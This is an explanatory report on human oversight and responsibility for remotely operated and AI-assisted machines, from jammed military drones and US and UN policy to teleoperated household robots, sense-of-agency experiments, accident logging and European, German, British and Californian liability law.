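Suppose an operator sees a military truck parked on an empty road, picks it as the target and orders a strike. Then the link drops. From that moment, the approval rests on a picture that gets older every second. The truck may drive off at 54 km/h. If civilians come along the road at random, once every ten minutes on average, then

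chance that a civilian has arrived = 1 − e^(−time ÷ 10 minutes)

| Time since the last picture | How far the truck may have gone | Chance that a civilian has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 150 m | 2% |
| 1 minute | 900 m | 10% |
| 5 minutes | 4.5 km | 39% |
| 30 minutes | 27 km | 95% |

Last-stretch guidance is comparable to artillery fire only while the target truck stays parked. Defenders can point out that nobody can call back a shell either, and a shell may be in the air for longer than ten seconds. But if the truck drives into a crowded market, the drone follows it and hits the market, while a shell would land on the empty road where the gunner aimed.

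So it matters what the operator authorised. The order could mean this truck on this road, this truck wherever it goes, or any truck like it. The operator may never have thought about the difference, and the result then depends on how the software works. If the truck passes behind trees and the tracking program locks on to a similar truck that comes out the other side, the program has selected a new target, and a semi-autonomous weapon has acted as an autonomous one without anyone intending it.

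Designers can make an approval expire. For example, the drone might abandon its attack 15 seconds after losing the link, or as soon as the truck leaves a marked area. These limits reduce the risk, but they don't help if a school bus pulls up beside the truck after five seconds. An armed drone also has no easy safe state, because after aborting an attack it still carries explosives and has to come down somewhere.

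While the link is down, nobody can call off the strike remotely, even if a commander has ordered a ceasefire or the crew of the targeted truck is surrendering. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Ukraine and Russia, requires attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. But the operator can't see what the drone's camera records, even if it shows a school bus. The drone's software could break off the attack if it recognised such changes.

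The handover is also unusual because an enemy with a jammer can force it at a moment that neither the operator nor the drone's designer chose.

### The American rules

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive first issued in 2012. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify what level is appropriate, so it could allow a person's judgment to end with the decision to launch. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares this wording with the British and NATO versions. Britain's phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement", is just as open to interpretation.

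The directive sets out how the Pentagon may approve weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. Three senior officials must agree before formal development begins and again before troops receive the weapon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is misleading if it means a person approves each strike.

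A purely semi-autonomous weapon doesn't need this review, so a drone that only pursues targets picked by its operator is exempt. It would need approval if a software update let it pick its own targets. The directive also exempts some weapons that an operator supervises, such as those that defend a base by shooting down incoming missiles or drones.

Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the review is. Breaking Defense notes that the deputy defence secretary can waive most of it for "urgent military need". It also notes that in 2019 the Pentagon said no weapon had yet been required to go through it. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Pentagon has still disclosed little about which weapons have been reviewed.

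The directive only partly addresses lost links. A weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. A jammed drone can't get that input, so if it can't stay within those limits, it must end the attack. But the directive sets no maximum time, and the arrival of a bus within the permitted time doesn't by itself trigger the rule. FAS records that the 2012 version already listed "communications degradation" among the causes of unintended attacks.

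On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. No new version appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 wording is the best available guide to US policy.

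The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. When a drone is fully jammed, nobody can monitor or correct it from outside. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on. An arms supplier that found a fault in its weapons would therefore need the government's agreement to halt them.

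Some in Congress fear that a quick rewrite will weaken the safeguards. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned of risks to US troops and allies if the Pentagon shortened testing or limited operators' use of their own judgment. A Senate committee has since approved a defence bill that stresses human judgment but also endorses autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS points out that the bill does not define "human judgment". In late October, Price (2026) reported in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* that Congress was still considering safeguards.

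Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a Pentagon plan for a new command that would bring the military's scattered drone work together and begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to build unmanned forces quickly and cheaply.

### The United Nations talks

The international talks due to settle the matter in 2026 failed to do so. They took place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on binding rules to start by the end of the year. The Cove also cites a joint statement from September 2025, in which 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from an existing draft.

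ABC News reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations at the November 2026 conference. The proposal failed, and on 21 November the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from both Russia and the United States, and notes that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

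The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. The campaigners seem closer to the truth, because Russia keeps its veto for two more years of talks under the same voting rule. The laws of war still apply to every drone strike, but they were written for attackers who could watch or at least foresee what their weapons would do.

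### Should a person decide on every strike?

People who want a human decision for each strike argue that judging a target takes more than recognising its shape. A tractor may be towing a captured gun or a plough. A soldier on the ground may be taking cover, or may be too badly wounded to fight and therefore legally protected. They also worry that a fault in a target-recognition program could repeat the same mistake in every drone that runs it, whereas a tired operator can make only one mistake at a time.

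Their opponents reply that human decisions in war are often poor. An FPV operator may have a few seconds of grainy video and good reason to be afraid. A person who approves targets proposed by software can also start approving everything, like a robotaxi agent who finds that "yes" is nearly always the right answer. Under the current definitions, a drone can count as semi-autonomous because someone pressed a button, even if a program found the target and the person barely looked. CSIS argues for treating the targeting software itself as a weapon, which would bring that problem under the rules. Poor human decisions are a much stronger argument for giving people more time and better pictures than for removing them.

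Supporters of onboard autonomy also claim that it can be more precise. The White House memorandum refers to AI enabling precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. The claim is plausible for the last stretch of a flight. If jamming cuts an FPV drone's link 200 metres short of a truck, the drone may fall on a house, whereas guidance software would probably have taken it to the truck. But steering accurately to a chosen target doesn't show that software can choose the right one. To show that software chooses better than people, an army would have to publish how often its drones struck civilians or legally protected soldiers with and without a human decision. The Ukrainian figures only count hits, so they can't be used to make that comparison.

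No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, and navies have long used guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. Such a gun fires at fast objects over open water, where there are far fewer civilians to mistake for targets than a drone would encounter while searching a village. Onboard autonomy may therefore be lawful in one place and reckless in another, and a person has to judge that before launch. Last-stretch guidance seems defensible when a person has picked the target and the drone arrives within seconds. After several minutes without contact, the person's decision is no longer a reliable guide to what the drone will hit.

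The dispute also involves AI companies. Arms Control Today reports that in February and March 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

### Civilian drones

Civil aviation rules are instead based on the idea that a drone without a link should end its flight safely. The European Union requires several classes of drone to have a reliable way to regain a lost link or to end the flight in a way that reduces danger to others. Most camera drones do this by flying back to their starting point or landing. The EU also defines a flight as autonomous if the pilot can't intervene, and bans autonomous flights in its lowest-risk category, which covers most hobby flying.

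US rules for small drones make one person, the remote pilot in command, directly responsible for the flight. That pilot must make sure beforehand that the drone won't unduly endanger anyone if control fails for any reason. A lost link therefore doesn't excuse the pilot, who has to consider before takeoff where the drone would come down.

This default does little harm because a parcel can arrive late and a photographer can try again. Deliberate jamming is also less of a problem. But civilian drones may no longer each have a named pilot as they become more automated. In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight that would no longer require a traditional pilot for each drone. A company's operations supervisor would be responsible for safety, with flight coordinators ready to step in.

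## Who is responsible for what the robot does

Rules can make one person responsible for a machine, as American drone rules do, but it can still be hard to establish what that person did, especially if software was also moving the machine. Investigators would start by asking the operator, but experiments suggest that operators can be wrong about their own part in a movement.

### Whether operators can tell what they did

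Sense of agency is the experience of controlling your own actions and, through them, events in the world. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* uses this definition and cites research that links sense of agency to feelings of responsibility and regret. Researchers can measure it by asking people how much control they felt. They can also ask people to estimate the time between an action and its effect, because people tend to perceive that interval as shorter when they caused the effect on purpose.

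*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used both methods. Thirteen people supervised a simulated aircraft and had to avoid other traffic. At the lowest level of automation, they chose a new heading, set it with a wheel and pressed a button to engage it. The computer took over one more of these steps at each higher level, until people only watched. As automation rose, people gave themselves less credit for avoiding the traffic and judged the intervals to be longer, although the real intervals were the same. Their sense of control therefore fell as their actual control did. But they could see which steps they had performed, whereas an operator who shares an arm with an AI sees only the combined movement.

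Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, tested that situation with the blending rule, in which α is the AI's share of the command. Twenty-four people steered a robot arm to a can by joystick. The arm took a shorter path when α was higher, but people felt less in control. When they compared pairs of attempts in which α differed by 0.1, most noticed no difference. In a later test, people could set α themselves with a dial that started at 0.5. The average setting stayed at or close to 0.5 in more than half of the trials, and in two-thirds of those trials nobody moved the dial during the task. A company should consider how often people keep the default before it blames an operator for leaving α at a bad setting.

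Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, found that people can feel more in control even when they have less actual control. Seventeen students used two keys to steer a moving dot into a square. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 ms. In half of the trials, when the dot was heading roughly towards the square, the computer secretly ignored any key press that would turn it away. It ignored 31.5, 43.5 and 50.4 per cent of key presses at the three delays, respectively.

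Longer delays made the students feel less in control overall. But at 400 and 700 ms, they felt more in control when the computer ignored their mistakes than when it carried out every command. At 100 ms, ignoring their mistakes made no difference. Only one student noticed what the computer was doing. Wen and colleagues suggest that when a delay makes it hard to match each movement to a key press, people judge their control by the result, so they conclude that they steered the dot if it reaches the square.

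A shared goal can have a similar effect. In *Virtual Co-Embodiment* (2019), Fribourg, Ogawa and colleagues put 12 pairs of men in headsets and gave each pair one virtual body, which both men saw from the inside. The computer placed the body's right hand at a weighted average of the two men's hand positions. The men touched one of four spheres, then rated their control from 1 to 7. The ratings below come from straight lines the researchers fitted to the results.

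| Actual share of control | Each man chose his own sphere | Both men had the same sphere |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 100% | 6.6 | 6.7 |

Most of the change came from the actual share, and a 2026 cursor experiment, *The effects of prediction errors and movement speed on pseudo-haptic sensations*, found the same strong link. But men with no control at all still felt some when they were told which sphere the hand would touch. One said he sometimes wondered "if it was actually me who had moved the arm". An operator and an AI that are both taking a glass to the dishwasher also share a goal, so the operator may make the same mistake. (Both partners in this experiment were people, and an operator who knows that the other partner is a computer may feel differently.)

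The timing of the AI's help also affects users' sense of agency. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* describes a device that tightened a slipping grip. The help lowered users' sense of agency, but by less when it came 400 or 500 ms after the slip, about when users would have reacted themselves. At those delays, a few users reported high control and didn't notice the help, so they may have mistaken the device's movements for their own.

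An accident can also change how much control someone remembers having. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018) had people steer a dot to a target that switched unpredictably between white and blue. The target's colour on arrival decided whether the attempt counted as a success, so people steered in much the same way whether they succeeded or failed, but they reported more control after a success. An operator who honestly reports having had little control over a robot that cut someone might have reported more if nothing had gone wrong.

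Professional habits may lead operators to accept blame for a robot's mistakes. In interviews for *Human–robot collaboration in surgery at the nexus of knowledge, agency, and ownership*, most staff saw the surgical robot as the surgeon's avatar, and surgeons took responsibility for failures as well as successes. That makes sense for a robot that copies the surgeon's hands, but it would be a poor guide to responsibility for an arm that took half of its commands from an AI.

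According to *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, people's ability to see themselves as agents is key to assigning moral and legal responsibility. But an operator's feeling of control is weak evidence of who made a particular movement. The experiments used short tasks in which nobody could get hurt, so they don't show how often operators misremember real accidents. They do give investigators a good reason to check an operator's account against a recording.

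### The responsibility gap

Even with a perfect record of who moved what, it may be unclear whom to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and foresee its behaviour well enough. A learning machine acts on patterns nobody wrote down, so its maker and its user may both fail to meet that condition. Matthias concluded that when such a machine does harm, there may be nobody we can fairly blame.

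Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous weapon that chooses to attack soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could choose badly, the commander couldn't predict the choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for such deaths, so using the weapon would be wrong.

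This argument seems to apply to the kitchen robot, because its VLA learned from recordings of many people and no engineer wrote an instruction to swing a glass into a drawer.

One reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they can't predict how it will turn out. The owner of an aggressive dog can be responsible for a bite without knowing in advance whom the dog will bite or when. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that people decide how reliable a weapon must be, and can be held responsible for that decision and for whether the weapon meets the standard. If a company knows that a robot running its control policy drops one glass in fifty, and still lets the robot carry glasses past children, the company has chosen that risk.

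Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that robots usually act together with people who set their goals, supervise them and can change them, so we should look for responsibility among those people instead of treating the robot as if it acted alone. His argument is especially strong for a robot avatar, because it has an operator as well as a maker.

Compensation is an easier problem, because the law can make a company pay without proving that anyone was at fault. This doesn't satisfy people who want someone to blame, a problem John Danaher called a "retribution gap" in 2016.

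People seem willing to blame the AI itself. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, from November 2026, describes an experiment in which 300 people read about a legal decision made with low, moderate or high AI involvement. As AI involvement increased, the average rating of human responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7 fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87, while the average rating of the AI's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to 4.76. The stories described how much authority the human had, so the ratings partly reflect what readers were told. An AI can't pay damages or lose a licence, so blaming it may just take pressure off the company that used it.

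For robot avatars, the responsibility gap that Matthias described is probably narrow. It remains where a company has tested its robot carefully and the robot still fails in a way that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. In most accidents, though, someone will have chosen the AI, the delay limit, the speed and the rule for mixing commands, so the greater danger is that the blame goes to the wrong person.

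### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person protects the system and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of these accidents concentrated on the operators' mistakes and paid less attention to how the automation had made failure likely.

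A remote operator could easily become a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures of a system they only partly controlled. The operator was at the controls and can be named, while the injured person is unlikely to have heard of the mixing rule, the code that combines the operator's commands with the AI's. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, a 2014 review, warns designers to balance computer help and human agency carefully in systems where a supervisor is held responsible for failures.

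The best-known case since then only partly fits. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted her path. They also found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone and Uber had supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

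Vasquez had the power to brake and a duty to watch the road, so she wasn't merely a scapegoat. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a car that usually drove itself, and people do that job badly. Only Vasquez was punished in the criminal case, although she and Uber had both contributed to the death.

The legal-decision experiment is evidence against the stronger claim that people always blame the human. Its readers blamed the human less as the AI did more, but they had been told what the AI did. Someone who sees a robot break a glass, and knows only that a person was steering it, does not have that information. Whether the operator becomes a crumple zone, taking the blame for what the AI did, may therefore depend on whether the company discloses the AI's part.

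### Meaningful human control

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a way to prevent both problems. They argued that people have meaningful control over a system if it meets two conditions, called tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

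Suppose everyone agrees that the robot should never push a glass towards someone's hand. If the robot stops when a hand appears, its behaviour has tracked that reason, even if no operator was connected. It fails to track the reason if it keeps moving because the AI overrides the operator, even though a person was steering throughout. Tracking is therefore a better test than whether there is a human in the loop.

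The tracing condition concerns a person's knowledge as well as their position. An operator who hasn't been told how the software mixes commands can't satisfy it. The engineer who chose and tested the mixing rule might, and so might a manager who read the test results and approved the robot for use in homes.

Both conditions are open to interpretation. The resident may want the job done quickly, the operator may want to slow down, and the company may want useful training data. Designers still have to decide whose reasons the robot should follow. A company could also claim to satisfy tracing by naming a safety officer who has no power to withdraw the robot. A 2023 paper led by Luciano Cavalcante Siebert would rule this out by requiring a person's responsibility to match their ability and authority to control the system. This requirement would also prevent a company from placing all the blame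 on an operator who had only half the control.

### The broken glass

Suppose the robot is carrying a wine glass at 0.4 metres per second. The operator and the AI both command that speed, and the company has fixed α at 0.5. The resident opens a drawer 30 cm ahead of the glass. The operator's video is 300 ms old, the operator takes 250 ms to react, and a command takes 50 ms to reach the robot. The AI fails to recognise the open drawer. In this simplified example, the hand changes speed instantly.

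| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.00 s | The drawer opens. |
| 0.30 s | The operator's screen shows the open drawer. |
| 0.55 s | The operator commands a stop. |
| 0.60 s | The command reaches the robot, with the glass 6 cm from the drawer. The AI still commands 0.4 m/s, so the hand only slows to 0.2 m/s. |
| 0.90 s | The glass hits the drawer and breaks, and a piece cuts the resident. The operator's screen now shows the hand beginning to slow. |

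The operator couldn't have learned from the video that the stop had failed, because the first frame showing whether the robot had stopped arrived at the moment of impact. Any one of several changes would have prevented the injury.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A stop command from the operator overrides the AI | The glass stops 6 cm short |
| The operator commands 0.4 m/s backwards instead of a stop | The two commands cancel, and the glass stops 6 cm short |
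| The AI commands a stop 0.2 s after the drawer opens | The glass stops 14 cm short |
| The video has no delay, and the operator pulls back on seeing that the hand is still moving | The glass stops 12 cm short |
| Both commands are half as fast, and the operator pulls back on seeing that the hand is still moving | The glass stops 12 cm short |

An α of 0.5 therefore doesn't make the operator half responsible. In the last 0.3 seconds, all of the forward movement came from the AI, and the operator's command to stop could only halve the speed.

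The operator could have pulled back harder, but few people would unless the company had taught them that a stop command doesn't stop the robot. A reaction time of 250 ms is normal, so the better criticism is that the operator was moving too fast for a 300 ms delay. That would be fair if the operator knew the delay and was free to slow down, but much less fair if the company judged operators on how many glasses they cleared an hour.

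Most of the responsibility seems to lie with whoever combined a fixed α of 0.5 with slow video and no overriding stop. If one firm made the robot and another chose these settings, the maker may still share the blame for allowing them. The resident opened the drawer, but people routinely open kitchen drawers, and a household robot has to cope with that.

### What logs could and couldn't settle

An investigator could reconstruct this accident only from records made at both ends of the link.

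| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The video as the operator's screen displayed it, with times | What the operator could have seen, and when |
| The operator's commands, before any filtering | When the operator tried to stop |
| The AI's commands before mixing, its software version and its instruction | Whether the AI recognised the drawer |
| α, and who last changed it | How much each command counted, and whose choice that was |
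| The safety layer's input and output | Whether a limit should have stopped the hand |
| Joint positions and forces | What the robot actually did |
| Alerts, training records and work targets | What the company had told the operator to do |

Judging whether the operator reacted too slowly requires a record of the operator's screen as well as the video stored on the robot. The robot's video would show an open drawer at 0.00 s and no stop command until 0.60 s, which makes the operator look slow. Only the screen record would show that the drawer didn't appear on the operator's screen until 0.30 s.

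The operator station's clock and the robot's clock must also agree. Suppose the station's clock is 300 ms behind. In the combined log, the video will appear to have arrived instantly and the stop command to have taken 350 ms to reach the robot. Investigators would then blame the command link for a delay that occurred in the video link.

Germany's rules for remotely driven vehicles, in force since December 2025, are a useful model for logging. The *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025) requires the vehicle's keeper to store the remote driver's identity, the commands sent to the vehicle, its speed and its software version. The keeper must store the delay and other network measurements for the whole remote drive, and the other records from ten seconds before to ten seconds after any accident, near miss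 or lost connection. The keeper must also give the data to an injured person who needs it for a claim. The list of required data is designed for one driver in control at a time, so it leaves out α and the AI's separate command, both of which logs for a shared robot arm would need.

Engineers could use the logs to establish that the operator commanded a stop and that the AI kept going, but not whether the operator had been paying full attention until then. The logs might not explain why the AI kept going either. To find out, engineers could replay the same pictures through the same software, but some policies start each movement from random numbers, so the replay might differ unless the robot had stored those numbers too.

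Courts and regulators have to decide how careful the company should have been, because no one can determine that from a log. Whether 300 ms was too long, or whether α should ever have been 0.5 near a person, depends on what other companies do, what the tests showed and how much safety a resident may expect.

### European Union law

The EU's AI Act aims to prevent harm. Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, override it and stop it safely with a button or something similar. A stop command that only halves the hand's speed would probably not meet this requirement. A business that uses the system must appoint overseers with the right training and authority. Private people who use a robot at home don't have these duties, and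 neither do individual operators.

Article 14 isn't yet in force for any high-risk system. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed it in an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law took effect on 27 July. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws.

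The Omnibus removes machines from the AI Act's direct requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains this as a way to avoid overlapping rules. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements, including human oversight, to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until they do, neither law specifically requires human oversight of a humanoid that counts as a machine.

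The new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and makes the manufacturer responsible for safe design. Some machines that learn must record their safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. But these records are meant for authorities checking compliance, so they may not help an injured resident. The regulation also excludes many electrical household appliances, and it is unclear whether a humanoid that cleans kitchens counts as one.

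The new Product Liability Directive governs compensation for products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive covers older ones. A manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by its defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. Software is a product under the new directive, so the maker of a faulty AI can be liable as well as the maker of the robot's arm.

The injured person must normally prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A maker that claimed to have lost the log of α would therefore run a considerable risk that the court would presume a defect.

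The directive also prevents the manufacturer from paying the injured person less because someone else, such as the operator, contributed to the accident. This removes one reason for a company to exaggerate the operator's mistakes. If the injured person was careless too, the court may reduce the payment, but opening a drawer would probably not be enough.

If the robot worked as designed and the operator was careless, product liability doesn't apply. The resident would have to rely on national negligence law, under which employers are usually liable for mistakes their employees make at work.

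### Germany, Britain and California

Germany has the clearest rules for machines under direct remote control. A remote driver legally counts as the driver for as long as they steer or should be steering, so letting go of the wheel doesn't end their responsibility. The company that runs the system counts as the vehicle's keeper. According to *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, the keeper must pay for accidents even when it is not at fault, and the equipment's maker may be liable under product law. The keeper's insurance must also cover the remote driver. An injured pedestrian can therefore claim from the company and its insurer without proving that the driver made a mistake.

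The German rules also connect responsibility to delay. If the video and command delays together exceed 0.2 seconds, the system must warn the driver and display a lower maximum speed, at which the vehicle travels no further during the delay than it would have in 0.2 seconds:

new speed = old speed × 0.2 seconds ÷ current delay

At a delay of 0.25 seconds, the rule reduces 50 km/h to 40 km/h. In the kitchen, the two delays added up to 0.35 seconds, so the same rule would have cut the hand's speed from 0.4 to 0.23 metres per second. The operator would then have had time to see that the stop had failed and pull back. The ordinance covers only motor vehicles and expires at the end of November 2030, but a similar rule for robot arms would be easy to write.

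Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates human driving from self-driving. A company must apply to have a vehicle authorised as self-driving, and is then responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. If no one on board needs to be able to take over, a licensed operator must deal with problems during the journey. A person on board who could take over is protected from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

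Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle isn't driving itself if a person controls it, or watches it in order to step in immediately. An operator who shares the steering with an AI would therefore probably still count as the driver, and could be blamed for the AI's steering as well as their own. Much of the Act isn't yet in force. In 2025 the government planned to introduce the full system in the second half of 2027.

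California places responsibility for driverless cars on the manufacturer. Since July 2026, police who see such a car break a traffic law have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, because there is no driver to ticket. Ordinary law still determines who pays for an injury, and it also covers household robots in general. An operator can be liable for carelessness, an employer for its employee's carelessness and a maker for a defective product. Companies are less often liable for independent contractors, so an injured resident's claim may depend heavily on the operator's contract.

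| Law | Operator | Company running the robot or vehicle | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No direct duty | Must appoint capable overseers | Must make oversight possible |
| EU product liability | Not covered | Liable only if it also made, imported or substantially altered the product | Pays for harm from defects |
| EU machinery rules | No direct duty | Few direct duties | Must design the machine safely |
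| German ordinance | Answers as the driver | Pays even without fault | May be liable for defects |
| British Act | Answers as the driver if steering or ready to step in | Must handle problems if it holds an operator's licence | Often the authorised company, which answers for self-driving |
| Californian law | Liable for carelessness | Usually liable for employees | Receives traffic notices, and may be liable for defects |

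None of these laws makes a private owner primarily responsible for a robot that a company operates. That seems right. In the survey behind *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), 21 people felt less in control of a household robot when a third party programmed or operated it, and this affected their sense of control more than whether the robot was autonomous. An owner could still be at fault for ignoring a warning or disabling a safety limit.

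### Operators in another country

Suppose the resident lives in Lyon, the operator works in Manila and the company is based in California. French law would normally apply, because the injury happened in France. But a French court's judgment against the operator would have little effect unless a Philippine court enforced it, and an operator earning a few hundred dollars a month couldn't pay much anyway. French inspectors also can't enter the control room in Manila to check the equipment or the operators' working hours.

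EU law avoids part of this problem by holding companies responsible. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the AI Act applies to suppliers outside the EU if they sell their systems in the EU. Under the product liability rules, someone injured by a foreign company's robot can claim compensation from the robot's importer or another representative in the EU. These rules don't help much if the robot had no defect and the foreign operator was careless.

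Germany requires remote drivers and their control stations to be in Germany. The vehicle's keeper must employ the driver directly, and the driver must have held a licence from Switzerland or a country in the European Economic Area for at least three years. This lets German authorities inspect the station, question the driver and take away the licence. In 2023 the Law Commission, which advises the British government on legal reform, recommended banning remote driving from abroad until countries had agreed on how to enforce the rules. It also recommended that remote drivers shouldn't be liable for faults beyond their control, such as a failed connection.

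Banning operators from working abroad makes sense for a two-tonne car, but for a slow household robot it could make the service unaffordable. The EU has no licence for operating a household robot, and a foreign operator's licence would mean little if no European authority could suspend it. A more practical rule would let operators work abroad only if a company in the resident's country accepted full liability for them and carried insurance. That company should also keep a copy of the operator's half of the log, because the robot's half can record when a command arrived but not what was on the operator's screen.
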